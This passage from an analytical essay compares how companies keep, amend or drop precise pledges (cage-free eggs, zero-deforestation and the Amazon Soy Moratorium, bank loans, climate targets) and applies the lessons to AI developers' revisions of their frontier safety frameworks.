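| Walmart | 2025 | Supply, affordability and demand | Dropped the date; cage-free eggs were 20% of its shell-egg sales in fiscal 2022 |
| Kroger | 2025 | None mentioned | Changed the target to 70% by 2030 |
| Target | 2025 | None mentioned | Missed the date; about 70% of egg sales in 2023; later reinstated its plan |
| Albertsons | 2025 | None mentioned | Removed the 100% pledge but still reports progress |
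| Ahold Delhaize | 2025 | None mentioned | Moved the date to 2032 |
| Costco | None mentioned | None mentioned | Completed the switch |

The only grocer in the table with a known qualifier failed, but so did four without one. The table doesn't show how much the outcomes depended on wording and how much on the business model. Most grocers sell boxes of eggs to people who compare prices, and Faunalytics cites a study in which 55% of American consumers would pay nothing extra for cage-free eggs. A restaurant or food manufacturer can hide the cost more easily. Bollard and Buckland put the extra cost of producing cage-free eggs at 19 cents a dozen, which is less than two cents for the egg in a breakfast sandwich. The Humane League reports that McDonald's finished its American switch two years early. Unlike a grocer selling boxed eggs, a manufacturer can also change a recipe to use fewer eggs,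 as Conagra and PepsiCo have done.

Kroger and Target, whose pledges had no known qualifier, gave much the same reasons as Walmart for missing them. Walmart said its customers and suppliers had "not kept pace with our aspiration". Kroger said demand for cage-free eggs had grown slowly, and Target blamed bird flu and customers' resistance to higher prices. Walmart's written qualifier made its retreat easier to defend, but Kroger and Target apparently didn't need one to retreat from their pledges.

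Walmart also had some control over the conditions in its qualifier. It sets its shelf prices, which affect affordability and demand, and farmers are more likely to build cage-free barns if the country's largest food seller orders the eggs. Bollard and Buckland found that Target's cheapest cage-free eggs in Chicago cost $4.69 a dozen, $1.70 more than its cheapest caged eggs. In neighbouring Michigan, which bans the sale of caged eggs, Target sold cage-free eggs for $2.99. Bollard and Buckland want companies to keep these pledges, and they compared prices at a single moment, but the example suggests that a grocer can make cage-free eggs unaffordable and then cite the price as an obstacle. An AI developer that promises safeguards "when commercially feasible" would have similar control over whether that condition is met, since it decides how much to spend on the safeguards.

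Kroger's revised target was more detailed than the one it replaced, but it required less. WATTAgNet, a poultry trade publication, lists milestones of 33% by 2022, 41% by 2024, 54% by 2025 and 61% by 2028, on the way to 70% by 2030. These depended on "consumer engagement". Someone scoring pledges on their numbers and dates could still have rated the new one higher.

### How companies back out

Some companies stop reporting their progress. In mid-2025, Subway still said it would be fully cage-free by the end of the year, but it had not published its progress in years. Others delete the promise from their websites, as Albertsons and the hotel group Marriott did with their 100% goals. Both kept publishing figures, so outsiders could follow their progress but needed an old copy of the pledge to know what the companies had promised.

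Companies may also keep the promise in some countries and drop it elsewhere. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release from animal advocates, covers ten multinationals that promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025. Unilever reports 100% cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania, from 2023, is 7%. It has said it will end the global commitment. Kraft Heinz's policy of September 2026 applies only to North America and Europe. Elsewhere the company will "continue to monitor the availability and affordability of cage-free eggs". The caterer Sodexo has extended its timeline to as late as 2035 in some countries, and the hotel group Radisson no longer wants to set public dates where it sees no credible way to meet them.

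These multinationals offer a better comparison than the grocers, because each made the same promise for every region. The hotel group IHG says 99.2% of its American hotels were in line with its pledge in 2025, compared with none in Greater China. The company and the wording were the same, so local supply, law and public pressure must explain most of the difference. Hotels that serve no eggs count as meeting the pledge, which inflates the American figure by an unknown amount but can't explain the zero in Greater China. Mukha (2026) reports in *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China* that most businesses that promised cage-free eggs in China by 2025 haven't delivered.

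Even "100% cage-free" leaves some room for interpretation. Where the supply of cage-free eggs is unreliable, a company can use caged eggs and offset them by paying for extra cage-free eggs elsewhere. This may help as many hens, but a hotel guest who has read the pledge would probably not expect to be served caged eggs.

A company can also reinstate a pledge after breaking it. Humane World for Animals says Target and Ahold Delhaize reinstated and strengthened their plans after pressure from campaigners, adding specific steps and public reporting. Anyone checking Target's pledge in July 2025 would have found a missed deadline and no new one, so the date of the check affects the result.

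### Laws, bird flu and campaigns

Some companies would have bought cage-free eggs without promising to. Ten American states have banned cages for laying hens or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens. A grocer that makes a quarter of its egg sales in states where it can't sell caged eggs will report at least 25% cage-free even if it ignores its pledge everywhere else. Walmart, Kroger, Target and several other laggards appear to have reached at least 25%, and Bollard and Buckland concede that state laws may be the main reason. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Activists pressure Target to set new goal* (2025) attributes the growth of the cage-free flock largely to those laws. The EU banned the old type of cage in 2012 but still allows larger "enriched" cages, so the law explains only part of the shift to cage-free eggs there.

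Laws probably don't explain all of the growth in cage-free housing. Faunalytics describes a study of 44 countries over 13 years in which each new company pledge was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens living cage-free, or 3.5 points per hundred pledges, after allowing for legislation. But campaigners may have won more pledges in countries where farmers were already going cage-free, and the study doesn't compare precise pledges with vague ones.

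Bird flu is a better excuse for some companies than for others. It killed tens of millions of American hens and pushed egg prices to record levels. But Bollard and Buckland point out that US Foods and Chick-fil-A, which both cited bird flu, had made little progress before the outbreak, and that the supply of caged eggs fell more than the supply of cage-free eggs. In a survey of large American egg producers published in January 2025, about half expected no shortage of cage-free eggs that year or the next, and nearly all the rest expected only brief shortages.

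Campaigns are the cause most closely connected to wording. In July 2025 activists delivered nearly 200,000 signatures to Target's headquarters to protest its missed deadline. They could do this because Target had named a year and a percentage. If it had promised to "work towards better conditions for hens", they would first have had to argue about what it was obliged to do. Precision probably helps these pledges most by making it easier to protest when they are broken, but this works only when somebody organizes the protest, and not always then. Kroger has also faced protests, including at its headquarters, and in May 2026 it still had no public plan to remove cages completely, according to Animal Equality's *Kroger chose cages. Now it's facing a global reckoning* (2026).

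## Which zero-deforestation pledges were kept?

Companies that promise "zero deforestation" can mean quite different things by it, whereas most people can agree on whether a hen is in a cage. Since about 2010, hundreds of companies that grow, trade or sell soy, palm oil, beef and timber have made this promise. Individual companies' pledges have mostly had disappointing results. Soy traders in the Brazilian Amazon achieved much more with a joint ban, the Amazon Soy Moratorium, but most of them left it in early 2026.

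### What "zero deforestation" leaves open

A zero-deforestation pledge can set a gross target, which forbids all clearing of forest, or a net target, which lets new trees make up for lost ones. If a palm oil company's suppliers clear 1,000 hectares of old rainforest and plant 1,000 hectares of eucalyptus elsewhere, the company has broken a gross target but met a net one, although the plantation is a poor replacement for the rainforest. Some companies promise only to avoid illegal deforestation, which requires little more than obeying the law.

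Pledges also need to define "forest". If it means land where trees cover more than 30% of the ground, a company can buy crops from cleared savannah that had 25% cover without breaking its pledge. Bager and Lambin (2022), in *How do companies implement their zero-deforestation commitments*, cite an estimate that the pledges potentially protect only 34% to 74% of the world's forests, because companies define forests differently.

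A complete pledge also needs two dates, a cut-off date for clearing land and a deadline for acting. By the deadline, the company will stop buying crops from land that farmers cleared after the cut-off date. "Zero deforestation by 2020" leaves unclear whether the company may buy soy in 2021 from land that a farmer cleared in 2015, even though it sounds exact.

*Criteria for effective zero-deforestation commitments*, by Garrett, Levy and colleagues, proposes eleven features that should make a pledge more effective. It applies them to 52 pledges using 2016 data from Forest 500, a project that tracks the companies with the most influence over tropical deforestation. Only 52 of the 250 companies in that data had made a pledge.

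| Feature | How far the pledges had it |
|---|---|
| Gross target instead of net | Moderate |
| Broad definition of forest | High |
| Working system for checking suppliers | Moderate |
| Reliable forest maps in the region | Moderate |
| Supportive laws, politics and finance in the region | Moderate |
| Region where farms are rapidly replacing forest | Moderate |
| Large combined market share | Low |
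| Early cut-off date and deadline | Moderate |
| All threatened ecosystems covered | Low |
| Indirect suppliers covered | High |
| Many commodities covered | High |

Several of these features are unrelated to the text of a pledge, and the others mostly concern how much it demands rather than how precise it is. A net target, for example, can be just as precise as a gross one. Garrett and her colleagues also judged the design of the pledges, not their results, so the table doesn't show that the better-designed ones saved more forest.

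Companies often pledged more than they could check. Most pledges nominally covered the whole world, but 88% relied on certification schemes, which farmers can choose not to join. Palm oil companies with some kind of deforestation policy handled 65% of world production, but the scheme the palm oil pledges relied on covered only about 20%.

### How a distant date can speed up clearing

About half of the pledges set a future deadline, and Garrett and colleagues warn that this can cause a rush to clear land before the deadline. Suppose the main soy traders announce in 2014 that they won't buy soy from land cleared after 2020. A hectare of soy earns a farmer $300 a year if every trader will buy the crop, but only $200 if the farmer has to sell to traders that made no promise. A farmer who was planning to clear forest in 2023 would then earn $100 more per hectare each year by clearing it in 2020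 instead. The traders could keep their promise and still cause the forest to be cleared sooner.

The incentive is weaker if the cut-off date is in the past and only the deadline is in the future. Land that the farmer clears in 2015 will then become ineligible in 2020, but the farmer can get several harvests from it first and may hope that the traders will postpone the deadline. Similarly, an AI developer that promised stricter safeguards for every model released after next January could be tempted to rush a model out in December.

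Cut-off dates set in the past have drawbacks too. People who cleared forest before the date face no penalty, which can seem unfair to farmers who held back. Companies also exclude suppliers who cleared forest after it, including some who might have agreed to stop. Those suppliers may then keep clearing and sell to less demanding buyers. Garrett and her colleagues therefore suggest that companies start acting immediately but give such suppliers a short time to stop, as long as they have a clear plan.

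### What the company pledges achieved

In 2010 the Consumer Goods Forum, an association of more than 400 manufacturers and retailers, pledged to help achieve zero net deforestation by 2020. Hundreds of companies made similar promises, and according to Bager and Lambin, the companies that set a 2020 deadline largely missed it. Companies also missed targets for 2025. In 2026 Forest 500 rated only 19 companies as leaders and found that 168 had no pledge and 14 had weakened theirs.

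None of these figures is a compliance rate like the 92% that campaigners report for cage-free eggs. Companies rarely publish enough information for outsiders to calculate one. Bager and Lambin cite a finding that just four companies followed best practice in disclosing what they had done about their pledges.

A better test is whether companies changed what they bought after making a pledge. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2020), quoted by Bager and Lambin, examined this for traders of Brazilian soy and found "no evidence of additional reductions in the deforestation risk of committed actors". Deforestation risk here is the risk that a trader's soy came from newly cleared land, so the finding doesn't show which traders broke their word. But it suggests that the pledges had little effect on buying.

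Bager and Lambin interviewed 25 company representatives and ten outside experts to find out what was going wrong. Companies often had nobody senior in charge of the pledge and gave it too little money. They struggled to fit it into their ordinary purchasing and to manage suppliers, especially small farms. They also complained that there were no common standards and that competitors bought from anyone. Many described carrying out the pledge as a "journey", even though it had a deadline.

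But these companies had decided for themselves how much to spend on their promise, as do governments that blame a lack of capacity for breaking a treaty. The companies interviewed were also self-selected, since Bager and Lambin contacted more than 150 and over 50 refused even with a guarantee of anonymity. Those that agreed had some reason to present their failures as practical difficulties.

A company can keep its pledge without saving any forest. Suppose a region has 100 soy farms of equal size, and 20 of them grow soy on newly cleared land. Traders with 40% of the market promise to avoid those 20. They can buy from 40 of the other 80 farms, while their competitors buy from the remaining 60. The traders keep their promise, but no farmer has to change anything. If traders with 90% of the market make the same promise, they need 90 acceptable farms and can find only 80. The other buyers need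 ten farms, so at least ten of the farms with newly cleared land can't sell their crop.

### How the soy moratorium worked

The Amazon Soy Moratorium came close to the 90% case, since the companies it covered bought about 90% of the soy grown in the region. In May 2006 the campaign group Greenpeace published a report linking three American grain traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to the destruction of the Amazon. Two months later, Brazil's main associations of soy processors and grain exporters announced a two-year ban on buying soy from newly cleared land there. They kept renewing the ban for a year or two at a time, and in 2016 extended it indefinitely.

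The rule was short and exact. At first it barred soy grown on land cleared after 24 July 2006. The members later moved the date to 22 July 2008 to match a cut-off in Brazil's revised Forest Code. This change allowed soy from land cleared in the two years between those dates. The target covered gross deforestation, so a farmer couldn't make up for cleared forest by planting trees.

A working group of traders, campaigners and government agencies checked compliance for all the traders. Each year it commissioned satellite maps of soy fields and compared new fields with the government's record of deforestation. A public land register and field visits helped connect each violation to a farm. The group produced a list of offending farms, which every trader had to consult before buying. Traders therefore didn't need their own tracking systems and couldn't interpret the rule to suit themselves.

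By the group's count, farmers planted about 64,000 hectares of soy in violation of the rule, or 1.4% of all soy in the Amazon. The traders had promised not to buy this soy, and the count doesn't show whether they did. It also misses some violations, because the group checked only municipalities with a sizeable amount of soy, usually more than 5,000 hectares. Farmers could try to get around the list by registering several properties under different names, and the rule allowed them to clear forest for cattle on a farm that grew soy elsewhere.

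Still, the change in farming was large. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly a third of new soy fields in the Amazon had come directly from forest before the ban. That share fell to almost nothing, even though the total area of soy more than tripled. Farmers could expand onto the millions of hectares that they and others had cleared before 2008.

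### How much forest it saved

Comparing deforestation before and after 2006 would give the moratorium too much credit. The Brazilian government was tightening its own controls at about the same time, and crop prices fell in the late 2000s. In 2020 researchers dealt with this problem by using a method called triple differences, which combines three comparisons:

- the years before the moratorium with the years after it;
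- the Amazon with the Cerrado, a neighbouring savannah region where the ban didn't apply;
- land suitable for growing soy with land that wasn't.

A fall in soy prices should affect soy land in both regions, and tougher policing of the Amazon should affect all land there. Only the moratorium should have an extra effect on soy land inside the Amazon.

After 2006, the yearly deforestation rate in the Amazon fell by 0.98 percentage points more on soy land than on other land. In the Cerrado it fell by 0.42 points more, a difference of 0.56 points between the two regions. In the full model, which estimated everything together, the estimated effect of the moratorium was 0.66 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.98. This is a 35% reduction in deforestation on soy land in the Amazon, or 18,000 square kilometres of forest saved over ten years, give or take 9,000.

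This is good evidence by the standards of research on voluntary promises. The regions had followed similar trends before 2006, and the result held up when the researchers allowed for several government policies. They found no sign that clearing had moved to nearby parts of the Cerrado, though they couldn't rule out effects farther away. Rausch and her colleagues mention evidence that some clearing did shift to other regions. The moratorium accounts for only about a quarter of the decline in deforestation on the Amazon's soy land, so it wasn't the main reason deforestation fell.

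Repórter Brasil (2026) describes a study in which a Brazilian competition institute denies that the moratorium reduced deforestation. An agribusiness group used the study in court, but experts the news outlet consulted said its methods were flawed.

The 2020 study also compared places where the working group did and didn't monitor soy, and farms that were and weren't on the land register. The table shows the change in the yearly deforestation rate on soy land after allowing for other influences.

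| Type of land | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Moratorium, but no monitoring or registration | −0.16 (could be chance) |
| Moratorium and monitoring | −1.14 |
| Moratorium and registration | −1.15 |
| Moratorium, monitoring and registration | −1.53 |
| Registration without the moratorium | −0.05 (could be chance) |

The rule was worded the same way in the first four rows, but it had no clear effect on unregistered farms in unmonitored areas, so precise wording didn't achieve much by itself. Monitoring and registration may not explain the whole difference, though. The working group chose to monitor places with a lot of soy, where a ban on buying soy was likely to matter most, and farmers who wanted to sell to the traders had a reason to register.

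### Why the traders left

Soy producers had long complained that the moratorium was stricter than the law. Brazil's Forest Code lets farmers in the Amazon clear up to 20% of their land, but the moratorium barred soy from any newly cleared land. Mato Grosso and other major soy-growing states responded with laws that denied tax benefits to companies whose environmental promises went beyond what the law required. The competition authority also investigated whether the traders were acting as a cartel.

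Brazil's Supreme Court (STF) first suspended Mato Grosso's law, then allowed its tax provision to take effect on January 1, 2026 (STF, *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT*, 2025). Most of the large traders openly withdrew that month, which ended their promise rather than breaking it. Repórter Brasil says ADM, Bunge and Cargill left because they feared losing state incentives worth billions.

Macia (2026) reports in *STF valida moratória da soja, mas mantém restrições* that on August 12, 2026, the full court found the moratorium constitutional and ended the legal and administrative cases against it, but let Mato Grosso and Rondônia keep their limits on tax incentives and land grants for participating companies. Three justices would have left the moratorium's validity to the competition authority. Justice Flávio Dino, who wrote the winning opinion, reasoned that companies may buy soy from whomever they like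 and that states don't have to reward them for it.

The moratorium is therefore legal but expensive to join. In Sá Pessoa (2026), *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium*, a Greenpeace lawyer welcomes the first half of the ruling but says the second half undermines the first. The soy processors' association spoke of the moratorium in the past tense, so Sá Pessoa infers that it is unlikely to return. Mato Grosso's soy producers have promised to fight any agreement that recreates it.

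Rausch and colleagues forecast that the end of the moratorium will cause an extra 14,000 square kilometres of deforestation over the next decade, give or take 6,700. They started from the 2020 estimate, which two of them had helped to produce, and assumed the benefit would be lost. Any error in that estimate therefore carries over to the forecast, which also leaves out recent changes such as the growth of biofuel production in the Amazon. A branch of the environmental group WWF paid for the research, and WWF's Brazilian branch took part in the court case in support of the moratorium. The forecast seems reasonable as a rough guide, but it will take years to check.

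They also argue that the ban cost soy farmers little. Farmers received about the same prices inside and outside the area it covered, and existing soy farms had only about 60,000 hectares of forest that they could still legally clear. If that is right, the promise was fairly cheap for the industry to keep until the states penalized traders for keeping it. The penalty changed the traders' incentives while the wording of the promise stayed the same.

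Most of the companies that left still have their own public commitments to reduce deforestation. Rausch and her colleagues doubt that these can replace the moratorium, because each company may check its suppliers differently and some may give up. They also oppose a proposal to restore the ban with a cut-off date of 2020, in line with European rules. An exact date deters clearing only if farmers expect it to stay the same. Farmers have already seen this one move once, and moving it again would encourage them to clear forest in the hope of a third change.

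### Was it the wording?

The moratorium's exact rule helped it succeed, but differences in wording may not fully explain why it succeeded and company pledges failed. Satellite images can show when someone cleared a field, but traders need a cut-off date to tell whether they may buy the crop. Rausch and her colleagues also credit the moratorium's clear rules, which every trader applied in the same way, with encouraging compliance.

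But the moratorium had many other advantages over a typical company pledge. It covered nearly the whole market for one crop in one region, and a shared system checked the farms. The government was fighting deforestation at the same time and supplied the satellite data and the land register. Greenpeace had shown that it could damage the traders' reputations. Because of these differences, we can't tell from the comparison how much the wording contributed.

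The G4 Cattle Agreement, a pact on Brazilian cattle, is a closer comparison because it also covers the Amazon, sets a gross target, and has a cut-off date, in 2009. Yet Garrett and her colleagues describe the evidence that it works as more uncertain. They think the likely reason is that slaughterhouses check only the farms that sell to them directly. Those checks can miss a steer that spent its first year on someone else's newly cleared land, whereas a soybean grows in one field, which a satellite can see.

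## Are precise commitments amended instead of broken?

Most of the large soy traders left the moratorium without breaking it, and Kroger replaced its egg pledge with a weaker one. Exact wording gives a company a reason to withdraw or weaken a commitment instead of breaking it. If a developer promised forty hours of testing and can spare only ten, it has to break the promise, renegotiate it or withdraw it. Had it promised testing "as appropriate", it could decide that less testing is now appropriate, without changing the text or telling anyone.

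An amendment is any change to a promise, including its withdrawal, after which the company no longer has to do what it originally promised. If companies amend the promises they would otherwise have broken, the record of the remaining promises will make companies look better at keeping their word than they are.

### Two compliance rates

Suppose AI developers make 20 precise promises. They keep 12, break two, and withdraw or postpone the other six before they fall due. A scorer who checks the text in force counts 12 of the 14 promises that came due as kept, or 86%, while a scorer who saved the original promises counts 12 of 20, or 60%.

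Both scorers counted correctly. The first rate measures how well developers follow their current rules, while the second matters more to someone who relied on a developer's original promise.

The two rates would be even further apart if the developers had loosened the six promises, instead of withdrawing or postponing them, and then kept the looser versions. Compliance with the text in force would be 18 out of 20, or 90%, while compliance with the original promises would still be 60%.

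An amended promise isn't always a broken one, though. A developer that replaces a promise of ten hours of testing with a promise of twenty, and then does the twenty, has kept the original promise too. If two of the six amendments were like this, compliance with the original promises would be 70%. A scorer therefore has to compare what the developer did with the original promise.

### Loans that both sides rewrite

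Bank loans to companies contain many exact promises. The contract fixes the amount, interest rate and repayment date, and usually sets numerical limits called covenants, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, followed 1,000 loans that listed American companies took out between 1996 and 2005. In 75% of the loans they could follow to an outcome, the borrower and lender changed the amount, interest rate or repayment date before the loan was due. For loans of more than a year, the figure was over 90%.

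Renegotiation typically moved the repayment date by about two years, on loans that originally ran for 3.3 years on average. But fewer than 18% of the renegotiations were linked to a missed payment or a broken covenant. More than half increased the loan, and more than half extended the repayment date. The old terms stopped suiting one side or the other as companies grew and credit became cheaper or more expensive.

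The 18% may leave out cases where a borrower expected to break a covenant and asked for new terms first. Roberts and Sufi also recorded only the first renegotiation of each loan and ignored changes that affected covenants alone. Roberts later found, in *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting*, that the typical bank loan is renegotiated five times, or about every nine months.

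All this rewriting can be efficient because the other party has to agree. Suppose a borrower has promised to keep its debt below four times its yearly earnings, and now wants to buy a competitor, which would take the ratio to 4.5. The purchase is worth $5 million to the borrower, and the extra risk costs the bank $1 million. A $2 million fee to the bank for relaxing the limit would leave both better off. If the extra risk cost the bank $8 million, any fee the bank would accept would exceed what the purchase is worth to the borrower, so the limit would stay. As Roberts and Sufi point out, either side can insist on the existing terms, so a change that both accept must benefit both at the time.

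The bank's consent protects only the bank, since nobody would have to ask the borrower's suppliers even if the purchase also endangered them. Nearly all these contracts contain exact limits, so the study can't show whether companies would have amended vaguer limits less often.

### Climate targets that vanished

A company that sets its own climate target can change it without asking anyone. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) traced the targets of 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Each target had run for more than three years and covered most of the emissions from the company's own operations or from the energy it bought.

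| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% |
| Vanished: no result disclosed by 2021 | 320 | 30.7% |

Of the companies that reported a result, 88% met their target, but only 61% of all the companies that set a target are known to have met it. These rates are very close to the 86% and 60% in the invented example.

Some of the vanished targets would have been met. Jiang and colleagues could check targets for cutting a company's total emissions against the emissions it disclosed, and found that 63% of these would have been missed. If the same share applied to all 320, about 118 of the companies would have met their targets, and the overall rate would be 72%.

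Jiang and colleagues think the group mixes companies that quietly dropped a target they expected to miss with companies that replaced it with a more ambitious one. Overall, the group cut emissions about as much as the companies that met their targets, but its members had more often been behind schedule in earlier years. The pandemic wasn't the main reason the targets disappeared, since only 15% of them did so in 2020 itself. Individual cases can be hard to classify, as with the Finnish airline Finnair. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that Finnair's 2020 target was missing from its financial statements when 2020 arrived. By then, the airline had set two other targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

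Journalists covered only three of the 88 missed targets and none of the vanished ones. All three companies had admitted the failure in their own reports. Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction to missed targets from investors, the media or the agencies that rate companies' environmental performance. Yet media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved when companies announced the targets. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target and face little penalty for missing it.

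Closer scrutiny may even encourage companies to drop targets. In countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, 34% of targets vanished, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find that removing a target does them less harm than missing it. Their other, less worrying explanation is that companies elsewhere may have reported successes that weren't real. But countries with a freer press had fewer vanished targets as well as fewer missed ones, so scrutiny doesn't always have this effect.

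### How AI developers have rewritten their frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks are more like climate targets than loans, because the people they are meant to protect have no say in amendments. All twelve frameworks in METR's survey provide for updates.

OpenAI's framework has a general rule that the company won't release a model with a "high" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception, citing the need to respond to shifts among leading developers. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, which the *Preparedness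 Framework* defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI's clause is more open than loosening a rule after a rival's release and explaining it later. It resembles a loan clause that raises the interest rate if the borrower's credit rating falls. Roberts and Sufi don't count that as a renegotiation because both sides agreed to it at the start. But OpenAI decides for itself whether its conditions are met, while a ratings agency sets the borrower's rating. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's clause drew criticism.

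The same revision strengthened some other parts of the framework and weakened others. OpenAI promised more detail on how it would design safeguards. It also cut its four risk levels to two and removed an explicit category for unknown dangers, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical post on LessWrong. The post concedes that the two lowest of the original levels could be called non-functional, since everyone had agreed that OpenAI could release medium-risk models.

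Anthropic publishes old versions of its policy and a log of changes, so its amendments are easier to trace. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter protection for more capable models. The table shows four changes that loosened or dropped a promise.

| Date | Old promise | New promise | Timing | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Reassess a model after three months of improvements | Reassess after six months | After Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests |
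| March 2025 | Define the tests for the next safety level by the time it develops models at the current one | Reconsider all danger thresholds whenever it upgrades safeguards | Seven weeks before it first applied level 3 | Dangerous abilities don't come grouped in levels |
| May 2025 | Guard against "most insider risk" at level 3 | Guard against "basic insider risk" | Eight days before it first applied level 3 | Theft by insiders adds little to the dangers that level 3 addresses |
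| February 2026 | Pause training if the required safeguards aren't ready | Delay only if it has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safeguards | Before models reached the higher levels | Unclear thresholds, little government action, and safeguards that one company can't achieve alone |

The May 2025 change concerns employees who might steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic's earlier text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats the company had to guard against. The new text excludes anyone who has access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request it. Because the new text defines each kind of insider, it would score higher on precision alone, even though it is less stringent.

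Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that someone seeking help with a weapon was more likely to trick the model into answering than to steal it, and that few employees could carry out a theft. The change took effect on May 14. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that on May 22 the company announced it had applied level 3 to its new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to need level 3, but its policy required that level unless it could show that the model was safely below the threshold. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's security would have met the old wording.

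The 2026 change was much larger. The previous version committed Anthropic to "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" if a model needed level 3 safeguards before they were ready. That standard was in place by 2026, so the pause would next have mattered at higher levels, whose safeguards Anthropic had left largely undefined. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI, calls the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet.

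Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still describes what the whole industry should do at each danger level, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Speaking to the press, it more plainly cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

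A footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a danger threshold without equivalent protection. The new policy reversed the default for cases where nobody knows how careful the rivals are. Under the old text, Anthropic would have paused unless it had reason to think a rival was being careless. Under the new one, it has promised to delay only if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, or strong evidence that every close competitor is careful. Companies keep much of the information about their safeguards secret, so this default matters a great deal. An April 2026 update clarified that Anthropic may still choose to pause, but does not require it to.

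Google DeepMind's framework, which had reached version 3.0 by December 2025, defines its first danger level for weapons as a model that gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Karnofsky noted that the 2024 version listed danger levels and possible safeguards without matching safeguards to levels. Google could therefore have chosen weaker safeguards for a given danger without amending the framework. Counting how often each developer weakened its promises would make Anthropic look worse than Google partly because Anthropic had made a promise specific enough to withdraw.

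New laws could make amendment even more attractive. California can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its published framework, so a developer that expects to fall short has more reason to change the text first. Anthropic and OpenAI have also written separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI's is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the company says it will continue to "evolve" its older framework to express its own approach. Separate documents may be sensible because the laws define catastrophic risk in their own ways, but they may also leave the voluntary promises easier to change than the legal ones.

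### Learning or escape?

Developers have good reasons to revise promises about a technology that changes every few months. Anthropic found, for example, that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Nobody writing these promises in 2023 could have known exactly how the tests would fall short.

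The other reading is that developers make demanding promises long before they have to keep them, then drop them as that time approaches. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe the policy's 2026 rewrite amounts to breaking the company's commitments.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a lead author of the new policy, argues that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But the post accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Its author had been pushing for the change for about a year, which makes a panicked reaction to one new model less likely. It also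 means that for months the public text promised a pause while a senior advocate inside the company was trying to remove that promise. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replies that Anthropic could have written the policy as conditional on other companies' behaviour from the start, and calls the change "massive".

The two compliance rates don't settle this dispute. The pause was an if-then commitment, and Anthropic says it withdrew the promise before the condition arose at the higher levels. If so, the promise was neither kept nor broken. To learn whether the amendment changed anything, a scorer has to keep watching for the old condition. If a later model reaches one of the old thresholds and Anthropic continues training without adequate safeguards, it will have failed to do what it originally promised, even though it is following its current policy.

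Timing is the most obvious evidence. A company that is learning should revise its promises at all sorts of times, while one that is escaping them should loosen them mostly when they are about to become burdensome. The May 2025 change looks like an escape by this test, because Anthropic had updated the policy only six weeks earlier and, in explaining the change, mentioned no discovery made in between. The 2026 case is less clear. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but added that this was getting harder to rule out. However, the more burdensome safeguards belonged to later thresholds. Crossing this one would have required a written case about the model's potential for sabotage, and Anthropic published a report on that risk anyway.

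A company's reasons for amending a commitment are more convincing if they depend on something it couldn't have known when it made the promise, such as the failure of the biology tests. Competition from less careful developers mostly doesn't meet this standard, because Anthropic had anticipated it in the footnote. The size of the change should also fit the reason. Being three days late is a weak reason to double a three-month interval, but Anthropic's claim that the deadlines produced worse tests is a better one.

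Learning should sometimes make promises stricter too. Anthropic's March 2025 revision added danger thresholds, and the 2026 rewrite introduced regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some cases. Two months later Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it consults on policy changes, the power to approve the choice of reviewers. These additions count against the view that Anthropic only loosens its policy. But publishing a report is a much smaller sacrifice than halting a model, so they don't show that the company would accept a stricter promise that required a large sacrifice.

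Advance notice would help outsiders object before a change takes effect. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect, but the 2026 version allows it to publish them on the day they take effect. In the new version, Anthropic also says it will "strive to avoid" making a listed safety goal less ambitious simply because it can't meet it. This rule addresses the right problem, but "strive" leaves Anthropic to judge how hard it tried.

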